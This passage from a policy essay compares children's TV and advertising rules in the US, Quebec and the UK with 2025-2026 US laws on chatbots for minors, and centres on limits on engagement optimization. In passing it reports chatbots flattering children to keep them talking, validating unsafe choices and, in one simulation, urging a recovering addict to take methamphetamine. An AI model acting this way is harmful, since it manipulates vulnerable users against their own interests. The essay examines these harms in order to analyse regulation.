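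The rule is clear but narrow. Brendan Carr, one of the dissenters, pointed out that *Team Hot Wheels* is lawful children's programming on its own. A station may spend half an hour on a toy line as long as the commercials for the toys run at another time, so the toy-based cartoons of the 1980s would still be legal. A comparable rule for chatbots might forbid a companion character from recommending a paid upgrade to a child. Like other content rules, it would be easy to check but wouldn't affect anything else the character does to keep the child talking.

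### How *The Jetsons* became educational

The Act set no minimum amount of educational programming for stations to air. When renewing a station's license, the FCC had to consider how far the station had served children's educational and informational needs, including through programs "specifically designed" to do so. The FCC's 1991 rules defined educational programming as anything that furthered the positive development of children up to 16 "in any respect".

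That definition was loose enough for stations to count many kinds of shows. According to On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?*, one station claimed that *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a space-age family, was educational because it taught children about the future. In *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996), the FCC conceded that some stations were claiming shows that no reasonable benchmark would count as designed to educate. It also found that some stations aired very little educational programming, though the studies it had received disagreed about the total because they defined such programming differently.

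Relabelling was also the cheapest way to comply. Stations earn money from advertisers, who pay to reach large audiences that have money to spend. Children are a small audience, and educational programs divide it further because a lesson for a four-year-old bores a ten-year-old. A station that took the duty seriously gave up revenue that its competitors kept. Stations that did make real educational programs had a reason to air them when they would displace little else. About 20% of educational programs aired before 7 a.m. On weekdays, 1.3 million children were watching television at 6 a.m., compared with 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

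The FCC responded in 1996 with a stricter definition of "core" educational programming.

| Requirement for a core program | The FCC's reason | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Airs between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. | Few children watch earlier or later | Read the schedule |
| Airs at least weekly, for at least 30 minutes | Regular programs are easier to find and can build on earlier lessons | Read the schedule |
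| Has a written educational goal and target age group | Stations must think about what they are teaching, and to whom | Read the station's report |
| Carries an educational label on air and in the listings sent to program guides | Parents can find the program or object to the label | Watch the program, read the listings |
| Has education as "a significant purpose" | A program must also entertain, or children won't watch it | Judge the content |

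The FCC also introduced a guideline of three hours of core programming a week. Broadcasters, advocates and producers worked out the terms with President Clinton at a White House summit, and commissioners then approved the guideline 4–0, ending a long internal dispute, according to Kidscreen's *FCC agrees to three-hour rule* (1996). Staff could approve renewals for stations that met the guideline, or that fell somewhat short but showed an equivalent commitment. The rest had to make their case to the full Commission, as Kidscreen's *Special Report NATPE* explains.

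Most of the new requirements concerned facts a parent could look up. Whether education was a significant purpose of a program remained a matter of opinion, and the FCC said it would ordinarily rely on the station's good faith. It expected parents to complain about false labels and planned to review programs itself only as a last resort. It was reluctant to judge content, and it decided not to make stations consult independent education experts.

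### Three hours and not much more

In a review published in January 2001, the FCC found that commercial stations were meeting the three-hour guideline. Seven years later, a study for the advocacy group Children Now found that 59% of stations offered exactly the minimum and only 3% offered more than four hours. Three quarters of stations aired all of their educational programming on weekends.

The programs' content was less impressive. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* describes a study of three episodes from each of the 30 educational programs that commercial stations aired most widely. Trained students scored each episode from 0 to 2 on six criteria of educational quality. The researchers rated 13% of the programs highly educational, 23% minimally educational, and the rest in between. They also found that 28% of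 episodes contained a lot of physical or social aggression, such as name-calling. According to Youth Today, the share of highly educational programs had fallen by more than half in a decade.

These grades are harsh. An episode with a middling score on every criterion got six points out of 12, which put it in the "minimally educational" group, and the top group required 11. A more lenient scale would have made the same programs look better, but it would not have changed the fact that three fifths of stations stopped at the minimum.

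Stations also continued to relabel entertainment as educational, though in a milder form. ABC's affiliates counted *Hannah Montana*, a sitcom about a teenage pop star, towards their three hours. The FCC had made this easier by treating social and emotional lessons as equal to academic ones, because almost any sitcom about friends includes some social lesson. Only a third of the programs in the Children Now study taught anything academic.

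### Univision's soap operas

The largest enforcement case also concerned a program labeled as educational. In August 2005 the United Church of Christ asked the FCC not to renew the license of Univision's Cleveland station. The station had listed *Cómplices al Rescate*, a soap opera about 11-year-old twin girls, as its core educational program. An expert hired by the church called any educational content in the show "at best" incidental, according to Education Week's *Education Federal File* (2007). A second group filed a similar complaint about a San Francisco station.

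FCC staff then read the reports of all Univision's stations and found the same pattern at 24 of them, as the FCC's *Shareholders of Univision Communications Inc* (2007) sets out. For about 77 weeks, the stations relied entirely on soap operas for their three hours. For another 39 weeks, they also aired an hour a week of a program that even the complainants accepted as educational. Each station was therefore potentially short by

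(77 × 3) + (39 × 2) = 309 hours

Univision agreed to pay $24 million, which Commissioner Michael Copps called the FCC's largest fine ever, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves Univision Sale*. That is $1 million per station, or about $3,200 for each missing hour.

Enforcement was weaker than the size of the payment suggests. The stations had named the soap operas in their reports, but the FCC didn't examine those reports across the company until outsiders complained, and the stations kept claiming soap operas as educational programs for more than a year after the first complaint. Univision also had an unusual reason to settle, because its owners were selling the company for $13.7 billion and the FCC generally doesn't allow a license to change hands while a complaint is pending. Because of the settlement, the FCC never ruled on whether the violations were serious, and other broadcasters didn't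 learn how much educational content a drama needs to qualify.

The three-hour count was easier to enforce. NBC and Telemundo conceded that they had sometimes aired too few hours and paid $495,000, according to Next TV's *NBC/Telemundo Pays $495,000 to Settle FCC Kids TV Investigation*.

In all these cases the FCC could withhold something the company needed. Chatbot companies don't need a federal license to operate, so a legislature would have to create another occasion for them to certify what they optimize, and set a penalty for inaccurate certifications.

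### Whether children gained anything

Broadcasters have become some of the rules' harshest critics. *Broadcasters Seek Flexibility in Meeting Childrens TV Programming Needs*, from their trade association, the NAB, calls the rules "outdated and ineffective" and argues that they fail children while keeping stations from airing what viewers want. This complaint is odd because broadcasters choose the programs, but it agrees with the Children Now study about much of the result. Their stronger argument is that children now have plenty to watch elsewhere. The FCC accepted this argument in 2019, as Shields (2019) reported shortly before the vote in *Relaxed FCC Rules Could Send Children's Programs on a Trip*.

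The FCC kept the three-hour guideline but made it easier to meet. Stations may now move some educational programs to their secondary digital channels and pre-empt them for local sports and specials, according to Next TV's *FCC Loosens the Lid on KidVid*. The FCC also changed the earliest start time to 6 a.m., which it had rejected in 1996 because so few children were awake to watch.

Defenders of the rules reply that the internet is hardly a safe place for children to find videos, and that three hours a week was never much of a burden. Barbara Wilson, who co-led the 2008 study, said that much of what television offered children was far worse than the educational programs. She also valued broadcast television because it is free to any family with a set. That argument was strongest in 1996, when more than a third of children lived in homes without cable.

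The guideline probably raised the amount of programming at the stations that had been airing the least. Whether children learned more is unknown, because the compliance studies measured hours and content and didn't test children. The FCC never required evidence of learning, which was the only way it could have found out.

### Naming a purpose and a measure

If a legislature ordered companies to train children's chatbots "to support learning and healthy development", a company could keep a reward model that predicts whether the child will send another message and say its purpose is active participation in learning, just as *The Jetsons* was relabeled as educational. The company's claim would be partly true, since children in the Dora experiments seemed to learn more when they said numbers aloud.

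A ban on a named measure, such as conversation length, would be closer to the cap on advertising minutes. An inspector with access to the training records could determine whether the company used that measure. But the company could switch to one that rises with conversation length, such as the number of topics a child discusses, and still comply, just as stations did by airing three hours of shows like *Hannah Montana*.

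The 1996 rules came close to a better arrangement by requiring stations to write down each program's educational goal and expected effects, but nobody had to check whether the effects occurred. A rule for chatbots could require the company to name the measure it optimizes and to show, with a separate test it doesn't train on, that children do better when that measure rises. Companion chatbots have no obvious test like this, so the requirement might amount to a ban on optimizing them.

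## Quebec's ban on advertising to children

Quebec banned nearly all commercial advertising to children in the same year that the FTC proposed its rule. The province's legislature passed the Consumer Protection Act on December 22, 1978, and the Act took effect on April 30, 1980, according to a study published by the Government of Canada (1986). The ban is still in force.

Quebec first restricted a feature of children's advertising. A regulation under an earlier consumer law forbade cartoons, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 1978 after Kellogg challenged it. The new Act forbade advertising to children, whatever techniques advertisers used.

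### What the law forbids

Section 248 prohibits "commercial advertising directed at persons under thirteen years of age". It applies to everyone involved in an advertisement, from the company that orders it to the broadcaster that airs it. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025), a submission to legislators from the agency that enforces the ban, says the ban also covers online influencers who receive free products in return for promoting them.

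The ban applies regardless of the product's merits. A commercial aimed at children is illegal whether it sells spring water or a sugary drink, so Quebec never had to determine which foods rot children's teeth, a question the FTC's staff had been unable to resolve. The law's rationale is that children are credulous and can't judge what a product is worth, and that because they have no income, advertisers should address the adults who pay.

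The harder question is when an advertisement is "directed at" children. Section 249 requires an assessment of the context, including three factors:

- the nature and intended purpose of the product
- the manner of presentation
- the time and place at which the advertisement appears

None of the three is decisive. Under the section, an advertisement can count as directed at children even if it appears in a program or publication meant for adults or a mixed audience.

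Suppose a dairy advertises a strawberry yogurt drink during an evening quiz show, when 5% of viewers are children. In the commercial, a cartoon bear uses the drink to rescue his friends from a volcano. The table compares this case with two variations.

| | Yogurt drink with the bear, quiz show | Yogurt drink with a dietitian, quiz show | Minivan with the bear, Saturday cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
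| Product | Appeals to children | Appeals to children | Made for adults |
| Presentation | Cartoon adventure | Sober talk about calcium | Cartoon adventure |
| Time and place | Mixed audience, few children | Mixed audience, few children | Mostly children |
| Directed at children? | Probably | Probably not | Probably |

A rule based on the share of children in the audience would have permitted the first commercial at any threshold the FTC's staff tested. Under Quebec's test, the bear counts against the dairy, and the mostly adult audience doesn't excuse it. The drawback is that the dairy can't be sure of the outcome. A station can time its commercials to check that they are within a limit, but the dairy has to guess how an official will weigh the bear against the quiz show's audience.

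### Irwin Toy and free expression

In 1980 the toy manufacturer Irwin Toy asked a Quebec court to declare the two sections invalid, according to OJEN's *Landmark Case*, a classroom summary. During the case, Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and the company added a claim that the ban violated the Charter's guarantee of free expression. The trial court had rejected the challenge, but Quebec's Court of Appeal held that the ban was an unjustified limit on expression.

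The Charter lets a legislature avoid this argument by declaring, for five years at a time, that a law operates despite certain rights. Quebec had made such a declaration for the Consumer Protection Act, but it expired in June 1987, five months before the final hearing, and Quebec did not renew it. The province therefore had to defend the ban on its merits.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), all five participating judges agreed that the ban restricted free expression. Advertising conveys a meaning, which is enough for the Charter to protect it. The court distinguished laws aimed at the influence of a message from laws aimed only at the physical results of an activity, such as noise, and put Quebec's ban in the first group. A Canadian law against training chatbots to prolong children's conversations might also fall in the first group, because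 the harm it targets comes from the influence of the chatbot's replies. If so, the government would have to justify the law.

The Charter permits "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can show that they are justified. The law must pursue a pressing and substantial objective. Its means must be rationally connected to that objective, restrict the right as little as reasonably possible, and not do more harm than the objective justifies.

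Quebec could use the FTC staff's final report to show that its objective was pressing, although the report appeared more than two years after the legislature acted. The court held that a government can't invent a new purpose for an old law, but can use the best current evidence to show that the original purpose still matters. The judges also had surveys of how other countries treated advertising to children. A ban was plainly connected to the goal of protecting children from manipulation by advertising.

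The dispute was mainly about whether Quebec could have chosen a less restrictive measure. Broadcasters elsewhere in Canada followed an industry code that allowed advertising to children but limited its techniques. The FTC staff's finding about indiscriminate trust also applied only up to age six, while Quebec's ban covered all children under 13. The majority accepted that milder options existed for "more modest objectives", but refused to make legislatures choose "the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". In its view, the legislature only needed to draw a reasonable line where the science conflicted, and the burden on companies was tolerable because they could still advertise to parents.

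Three judges took this view and two dissented. Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, thought that Quebec hadn't shown that advertising harmed children, and that a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt at proportionality. He found it ironic that governments usually defend limits on expression as good for the people whose freedom they limit. His objection is strongest for older children. The majority upheld the ban on advertising to twelve-year-olds mainly because it deferred to the legislature, rather than because of evidence that children that age were defenceless against commercials.

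### Whether the ban changed what families bought

The court had to decide whether the ban was justified, not whether it worked. In the best-known attempt to measure its effect, Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis studied fast-food purchases in household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992. Their main comparison, described in the University of Illinois' *Study: Quebec ban on fast-food ads reduced consumption of junk food*, was between French-speaking and English-speaking households. French-speaking households mostly watched Quebec channels, where the ban applied, while English-speaking households were less affected because they could watch channels from outside the province.

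The two language groups might eat differently anyway, so Dhar and Baylis used a triple comparison, which also compared households with and without children, and households in Quebec and neighbouring Ontario. The invented figures below show how this works, using the share of households that buy fast food in a given week.

| | With children | Without children | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking, Quebec | 32% | 30% | 2 |
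| English-speaking, Quebec | 42% | 33% | 9 |
| French-speaking, Ontario | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| English-speaking, Ontario | 42% | 32% | 10 |

In Quebec, the gap is 7 points smaller for French speakers than for English speakers. In Ontario, which had no ban, it is 1 point smaller. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference:

(2 − 9) − (9 − 10) = −6 points

Dhar and Baylis estimated that Quebec's ban reduced spending on fast food by US$88 million a year. Fewer families bought fast food in a given week, but those that did spent no less. Their paper reports a 13% fall in the likelihood of buying fast food, which the university's press release describes as a fall in spending.

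This is respectable evidence, but the surveys began four years after the ban took effect, so the study has no data from before it. The triple comparison removes any general difference between French and English speakers, between the provinces, or between families and childless households, but it can't remove a difference specific to French-speaking families with children in Quebec, such as a stronger habit of eating at home.

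An earlier study supports the same conclusion. *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children* (Goldberg, 1990) compared children in Montreal and found that English speakers, who watched more American television, recognized more toys and had more children's cereals at home.

Later research is less encouraging about what children see. Potvin Kent, Dubois and Wanless (2011), in *Food marketing on children's television in two different policy environments*, had 428 children aged 10 to 12 in Quebec and Ontario keep viewing diaries, then analysed the advertising in their favourite programs. The ban did not appear to limit the amount of food advertising the Quebec children saw, although the French speakers saw fewer promotions for candy and snacks. These results are compatible with Dhar and Baylis's, which use data about two decades older. The ban covers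 advertisements aimed at children, so children who watch family shows still see those aimed at their parents.

### Why it lasted

The Canadian court's deference explains why the ban survived its most serious legal challenge. If one more judge had accepted the dissent's stricter reading of the evidence, Quebec would have had to renew its declaration or lose the ban. But the FTC's proposal never got far enough for a court to judge it, so constitutional law can't fully explain the difference.

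Who made the rule mattered more. The FTC was an agency using its broad power over "unfair" practices, which Congress could take away while claiming to restrain bureaucrats. Quebec's elected legislature had passed the ban itself, so companies that wanted it repealed had to persuade politicians to vote openly to bring back advertising to children. The legislature had also let the government set details such as exemptions by regulation, so the government could adjust them without reopening the Act.

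Quebec's flexible test solved the problem of identifying advertisements aimed at children, which the FTC's staff had been unable to do. It let officials and judges weigh several kinds of evidence rather than choose between the advertiser's intent and the actual audience. Irwin Toy argued that this was too vague to count as law, but the court disagreed. Setting the age at 13 also helped, because a commercial made for children in general is much easier to recognize than one made for children under seven.

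Provincial politics is the hardest factor to weigh. Lise Payette, a former television host, sponsored the Act as a minister in the Parti Québécois government, which favoured independence for Quebec and had little reason to fear manufacturers based in Ontario or the United States. By the time of the Supreme Court hearing, the ban also had organized defenders, including a coalition "contre le retour de la publicité destinée aux enfants" (against the return of advertising to children), which intervened in the case. As the coalition's name suggests, the ban's supporters also had the advantage of defending the status quo. The ban had been in force for seven years, whereas the FTC had asked Americans to imagine television without commercials for children.

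### Packages, foreign companies and targeted advertising

Some advertising to children is still legal in Quebec. According to *Advertising*, by the consumer group Option consommateurs, regulations exempt shop windows, displays, containers and packages, as well as children's magazines and advertisements for children's shows. A cereal company can therefore print a cartoon tiger on its boxes even though it can't show the tiger on television. Exempt advertisements must still meet certain conditions.

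The law applies to internet advertising without having needed an amendment. *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky* (Larose, 2013) explains that legislators drafted it with television and print in mind but didn't limit it to any medium. It also applies to companies outside Quebec if they have a "real and substantial" connection to the province, such as broadcasting an advertisement there. Fines can now reach C$175,000 for a company, or 5% of its worldwide annual revenue in some situations.

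Proving a violation is the bigger obstacle. The Office de la protection du consommateur observes that people in the same region who watch the same television program generally see the same commercials, while people on the same web page may see different ones, depending on their profiles. Its investigators may therefore never see an advertisement that a company shows only to children, and a foreign company may refuse to hand over its records. The same difficulty applies to every chatbot reply, because each child has her own conversation.

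The agency suggested that legislators consider restricting how companies collect and use children's personal data, which would let the province act earlier in the process. This would move Quebec closer to an objective rule. A company barred from using records of children's behaviour couldn't use them to target children with advertisements, whatever the advertisements looked like, or to train a chatbot.

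### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has taken nearly the opposite approach for food. Since January 5, 2026, advertisements for "less healthy" products may not appear on television or on-demand services between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., or in paid online media at any time, according to ASA's *New rules and guidance for less healthy food and drink advertising*. Nobody has to decide whether an advertisement is aimed at children, because the rules cover any product that belongs to a listed category and scores at least 4 points for food, or 1 for drink, on an official nutrient scale, according to Taylor Wessing's *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising* (2026). A manufacturer can calculate the score before filming an advertisement, but this precision also makes the rules easy to avoid. Companies can still advertise a brand if viewers can't identify a less healthy product, and those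 with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK advertising rules on "less healthy" foods enter into force* (2026). The rules also leave out billboards, and campaigners quoted in BMJ Group's *Junk food advertising ban “loopholes” need to be closed, campaigners say* want them included. The government expects the rules to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and prevent about 20,000 cases of obesity, according to ADPH's *Ban on adverts for less healthy food and drinks comes into force* (2026). That reduction is less than two calories a day for each of the country's roughly 12 million children.

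## American laws on chatbots and minors, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, California legislators wrote limits on "engagement" into three chatbot bills. They removed the limits from two before passing them, and the governor vetoed the third. New York enacted a limit in October 2026, in a clause similar to the one in the vetoed bill.

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Few legislators have tried to regulate what companies maximize. Most 2025 proposals concerned transparency, safety protocols and the protection of young users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

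### Two California bills in 2025

An early draft of SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, had the most direct wording. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the draft would have required companies that offer chatbots to users to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

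The part about rewards is a precise feature rule. Suppose one reading app gives a child a gold star after every fifth page, and another gives her a star after each page with a probability of one in five. Both give the same number of stars on average. In the first app, a child who has just earned a star knows that the next one is five pages away, so she has a natural place to stop. In the second, every page is equally likely to bring a star, so no place to stop is better than any other. An inspector could tell the two apps apart from their code or from a log of the rewards.

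The part about engagement is much broader. It would have covered a chatbot that invites a child to come back tomorrow and practise her multiplication tables. Even so, it might not have covered a cliffhanger, which keeps a child in the conversation without encouraging her to do anything.

Neither part is in the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. That version requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if users might think it is human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

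AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was stricter. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), no operator could offer a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six things. Five were kinds of behaviour:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
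- offering unsupervised mental health therapy, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or her safety

The sixth item was "optimizing engagement in a manner that supersedes the companion chatbot's required safety guardrails", and the bill defined those guardrails as the other five.

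Under that definition, the sixth item, the engagement clause, prohibited almost nothing that the other items didn't already prohibit. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to maximize return visits, and the chatbot learns to agree with a child who has decided that she no longer needs her asthma medicine. The chatbot has put validation ahead of safety, so the company has already violated the fifth item. If the training only teaches the chatbot to stretch out bedtime stories, no guardrail has been superseded and the company has violated nothing.

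AB 1064's drafters saw training and design as the source of the problem. In the bill's findings, they blamed features "intentionally designed to encourage further dialogue and prolong usage". The legislative analysis, Tosney's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), traced sycophancy to reinforcement learning that favours good short-term interactions over well-being. It also quoted a chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations urging a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. But the bill regulated only what a finished chatbot was capable of doing.

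The Assembly passed the final version 60–8 and the Senate 31–6. Newsom vetoed it because its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent but thought teenagers had to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had made much the same argument. It said that ordinary information about weight loss could encourage disordered eating in a child, and that the company would be liable even if the model had no information about the child's illness. It also asked how a chatbot that may not put a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. This is a good example, because the bill had no exception for kindness. The standard of foreseeable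 capability is a deeper problem. A language model can produce almost any text, so a company could rarely show that its model was incapable of giving a bad reply.

Neither the objections that Tosney quotes nor the veto message is about engagement. AB 1064 failed because of its breadth and its standard of proof, so its failure is weak evidence of how a narrower rule on objectives would fare.

### California's attempt to define sycophancy

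Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on children and chatbots. Child safety advocates and civil society groups objected to its contents and to OpenAI writing its own rules, and the two organizations halted the effort. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, then built on the measure's framework. AB 2023 went to the inactive file on August 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026), and the legislature passed SB 1119 the next day.

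In June, SB 1119 still contained two definitions that could have made part of it a rule about objectives. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) gives both. A reply was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It was "excessively sycophantic" if it went so far that it would probably seriously damage the user's ability to decide freely. The bill required operators to prevent only excessively sycophantic replies.

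A nine-year-old might tell her chatbot that she would rather continue their story than do her reading homework, and the chatbot might reply that she has earned it because she is the best storyteller it has ever met. In such a case, a prosecutor would have had to prove three facts.

| What the prosecutor had to show | Where the evidence would come from | How hard it would be |
|---|---|---|
| The reply validated what she wanted | The transcript | Easy |
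| Its main purpose or effect was to optimize engagement | For purpose, the company's training and launch records. For effect, a comparison with other replies | Feasible with access to the company |
| It was likely to impair her autonomy or choice substantially | Expert opinion, or experiments with children | Very hard for a single reply |

To apply the word "purpose", a court would probably have looked at the company's purpose, because a chatbot has none that a court could examine. If the company had trained a reward model to predict whether children keep typing, as Chai did for its users in general, its own records would have been the best evidence of that purpose. No other clause in these bills would have made a company's choice of what to maximize part of the case against it.

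A prosecutor could have avoided the records by proving "effect" instead of "purpose". But flattery may please the child, keep her typing and make her more confident in her stories, and the definition gave no method for deciding which effect was primary.

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "an important step in the right direction" in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), but opposed it unless it was amended. By July, the industry coalition was arguing that "sycophantic" was a pejorative term with a subjective definition, and that the legislature should instead prohibit specific, identifiable conduct. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thought the ban was too vague to comply with and possibly unconstitutional. The committee also suggested that Padilla clarify the definition.

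He removed it. The enacted law, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An enforcer can apply this wording to a transcript without having to prove an effect on the child's autonomy. This rule is better for the nine-year-old storyteller, because calling her the best storyteller ever is plainly disproportionate. But the wording is still subjective, and it gives an investigator no particular reason to ask what the company trained the chatbot to maximize.

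Part of the old definition remains elsewhere in the law. SB 1119 defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, which is nearly the test for excessive sycophancy. But the ban on dark patterns covers only the interface for the features and controls that the law requires. It prevents a company from hiding the parental controls behind six menus, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that talks a child out of going to bed, which impairs her choice at least as much.

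### What SB 1119 requires

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Some parts of the bill had become stricter over the summer. The June draft barred push notifications only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during the school day, while the enacted law turns them off by default at all hours. It also disables the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

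The list of conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent also grew. In July the committee suggested aligning the bill with New York's, to meet requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy. The enacted list has several items missing from the committee's summary of the June text, including simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand her because of a special relationship, and encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Another item, already in the June draft, prohibits suggesting that she "needs to return frequently", so a company that maximizes return visits would have to do so without letting its chatbot ask for them.

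The time limits of one hour per session and two hours per day have gaps. The law doesn't define how long a pause must be to end a "single continuous usage session", so a child might stop after 59 minutes and start again a minute later. The daily limit applies to all of one operator's companion chatbots combined, so a child with apps from three companies could spend six hours a day on them. The limits can also restrict schoolwork. TechNet, an industry association, pointed out that the definition of a companion chatbot includes general assistants, which a 17-year-old may need for school. Only a parent with a linked account can raise the limit.

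Risk assessments bear more directly on product design. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the foreseeable harms to children and document measures that reasonably mitigate them. The assessment must describe the methods and summarize the results of any evaluations of each harm the law covers. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. The June draft made these assessments annual and required them to consider differences between age groups and data from actual use. Neither consideration appears in the enacted law's list of required contents.

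OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 would probably have counted as a substantial modification under SB 1119, since it changed how ChatGPT behaved with everyone. OpenAI would have had to assess the risk of severe psychological harm to a reasonable child before launch, and might have noticed the flattery. But it could have written a complete assessment without mentioning that return visits were part of the reason the update did better in an A/B test, because the law requires companies to assess the harms a design might cause, not to report the measure they used to select it.

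The requirements begin at different times:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect, including the duty to determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, conduct rules and limits on children's data |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for testing the safety controls with children and parents, and for the attorney general's complaint system |
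| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for existing chatbots' first independent audits |
| January 1, 2032 | Operators with annual revenue under $500 million lose their exemption from audits |

SB 1119 takes effect in January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours, but the replacement rules don't start until July. The text therefore seems to leave children in California with fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

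Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or her parents, can also sue over the crisis protocol, safeguards, defaults, notices and conduct rules. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, so a child could not sue merely because a chatbot's cliffhanger kept her talking all evening.

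### Whether an output can optimize anything

New York's S9051B lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" and forbids operators to provide them to anyone unless they have checked that the user is an adult. The list includes emotional appeals, flattery, sexually explicit material, and encouragement of secrecy or self-harm. It also includes claims to be human or alive or to have a relationship with the user, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of personal matters the user confided more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, advocates in California saw the bill as building on the language of AB 1064.

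Clause (k) covers design features that "generate outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The law does not define "optimize" or "engagement".

Optimizing means comparing alternatives by some measure and favouring those that score best. A single reply doesn't do this, but it can result from optimization or affect engagement. A court would have to decide which of the two the legislature meant.

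If the effect matters, a reply optimizes engagement when it keeps the user there longer than an ordinary reply would. Investigators could test this with experiments like De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells. However, a clear answer to a question about volcanoes may also lead to more questions. If the origin matters, a reply optimizes engagement when the company's system produced it by maximizing an engagement measure, whatever the user then does. The two readings give different results:

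| How the reply came about | By effect | By origin |
|---|---|---|
| The app drafted four replies and showed the one most likely to get an answer, and the child stayed | Yes | Yes |
| The company had earlier trained the model to prolong conversations, and the child stayed | Yes | Probably |
| The model picked up a plea from a novel, nobody had rewarded long conversations, and the child stayed | Yes | No |
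| The company had trained the model to prolong conversations, but the reply was dull and the child left | No | Possibly |

New York's text best fits the situation in the top row. It regulates design features by what they do "at any point during" an interaction, and an app that ranks draft replies by the chance that the child will send another message is optimizing while the child waits. Chai's system worked this way. The wording might not cover a company that finished all its training months before the child logged on, though the legislature probably didn't intend to treat the two so differently. A statute against *training* chatbots to prolong conversations might not apply to Chai's system.

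Clause (k) prohibits an output that optimizes engagement only if the output also supersedes the companion's safety guardrails. AB 1064 listed the guardrails it meant, but New York's clause has no list and refers to the companion's own guardrails, which gives companies an incentive to program fewer of them. Suppose one company programs its chatbot to suggest a break after 45 minutes, and the chatbot skips the suggestion to offer another clue in a mystery story. The company has arguably violated clause (k). A competitor that never programmed a break could have its chatbot offer the same clue at the same moment without violating the clause, because there would be no guardrail to supersede. A court could avoid this result by treating the other eleven items as the guardrails, but that would make the clause as redundant as its Californian model.

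The Business Council, New York's main business association, opposed parts of an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates to May 9. The Council called the engagement clause "vague and circular" and said nobody could tell optimizing engagement from giving a helpful answer. The charge of vagueness is fair. The Council also objected that the bill would treat chatbots' use of words like "I" and "my" as unsafe and let injured users sue for punitive damages. The enacted law keeps the engagement clause, but it does not ban pronouns and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

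The council's complaint about schools is also still partly valid. The law exempts a chatbot offered solely for research or technical assistance if it can't respond on other topics, but it has no separate exemption for education. A tutor that can discuss only fractions might qualify, but one that can also chat about the child's weekend would not, and would have to avoid presenting "I think you did a great job" as a personal opinion.

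The attorney general (Letitia James in 2026) could fix much of this. The law lets her office issue any rules necessary to carry it out, so it could define "optimize user engagement" by reference to a company's reward models, training data and launch tests. That would bring clause (k) close to a real objective rule, although companies would surely argue that a rule about training goes beyond a statute about outputs. It is unclear whether her office is interested. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that the governor's press release described six groups of unsafe features and mentioned neither flattery nor engagement.

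One of the law's remedies affects training more than clause (k) does. Besides seeking penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, the state can ask a court to make a company destroy "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data". A company that trained a reward model on children's conversations gathered through forbidden features might therefore have to destroy the model. But the remedy depends on how the company got the data, so it would not cover a reward model trained on lawfully collected conversations, even if the model's only function was to keep children typing.

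The bill's text sets a starting date of January 1, 2027, which ABC News and LaCasse also report. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June 1 instead, and warned that the governor's approval memo might signal changes to the law.

### Washington, Colorado and a classification of the clauses

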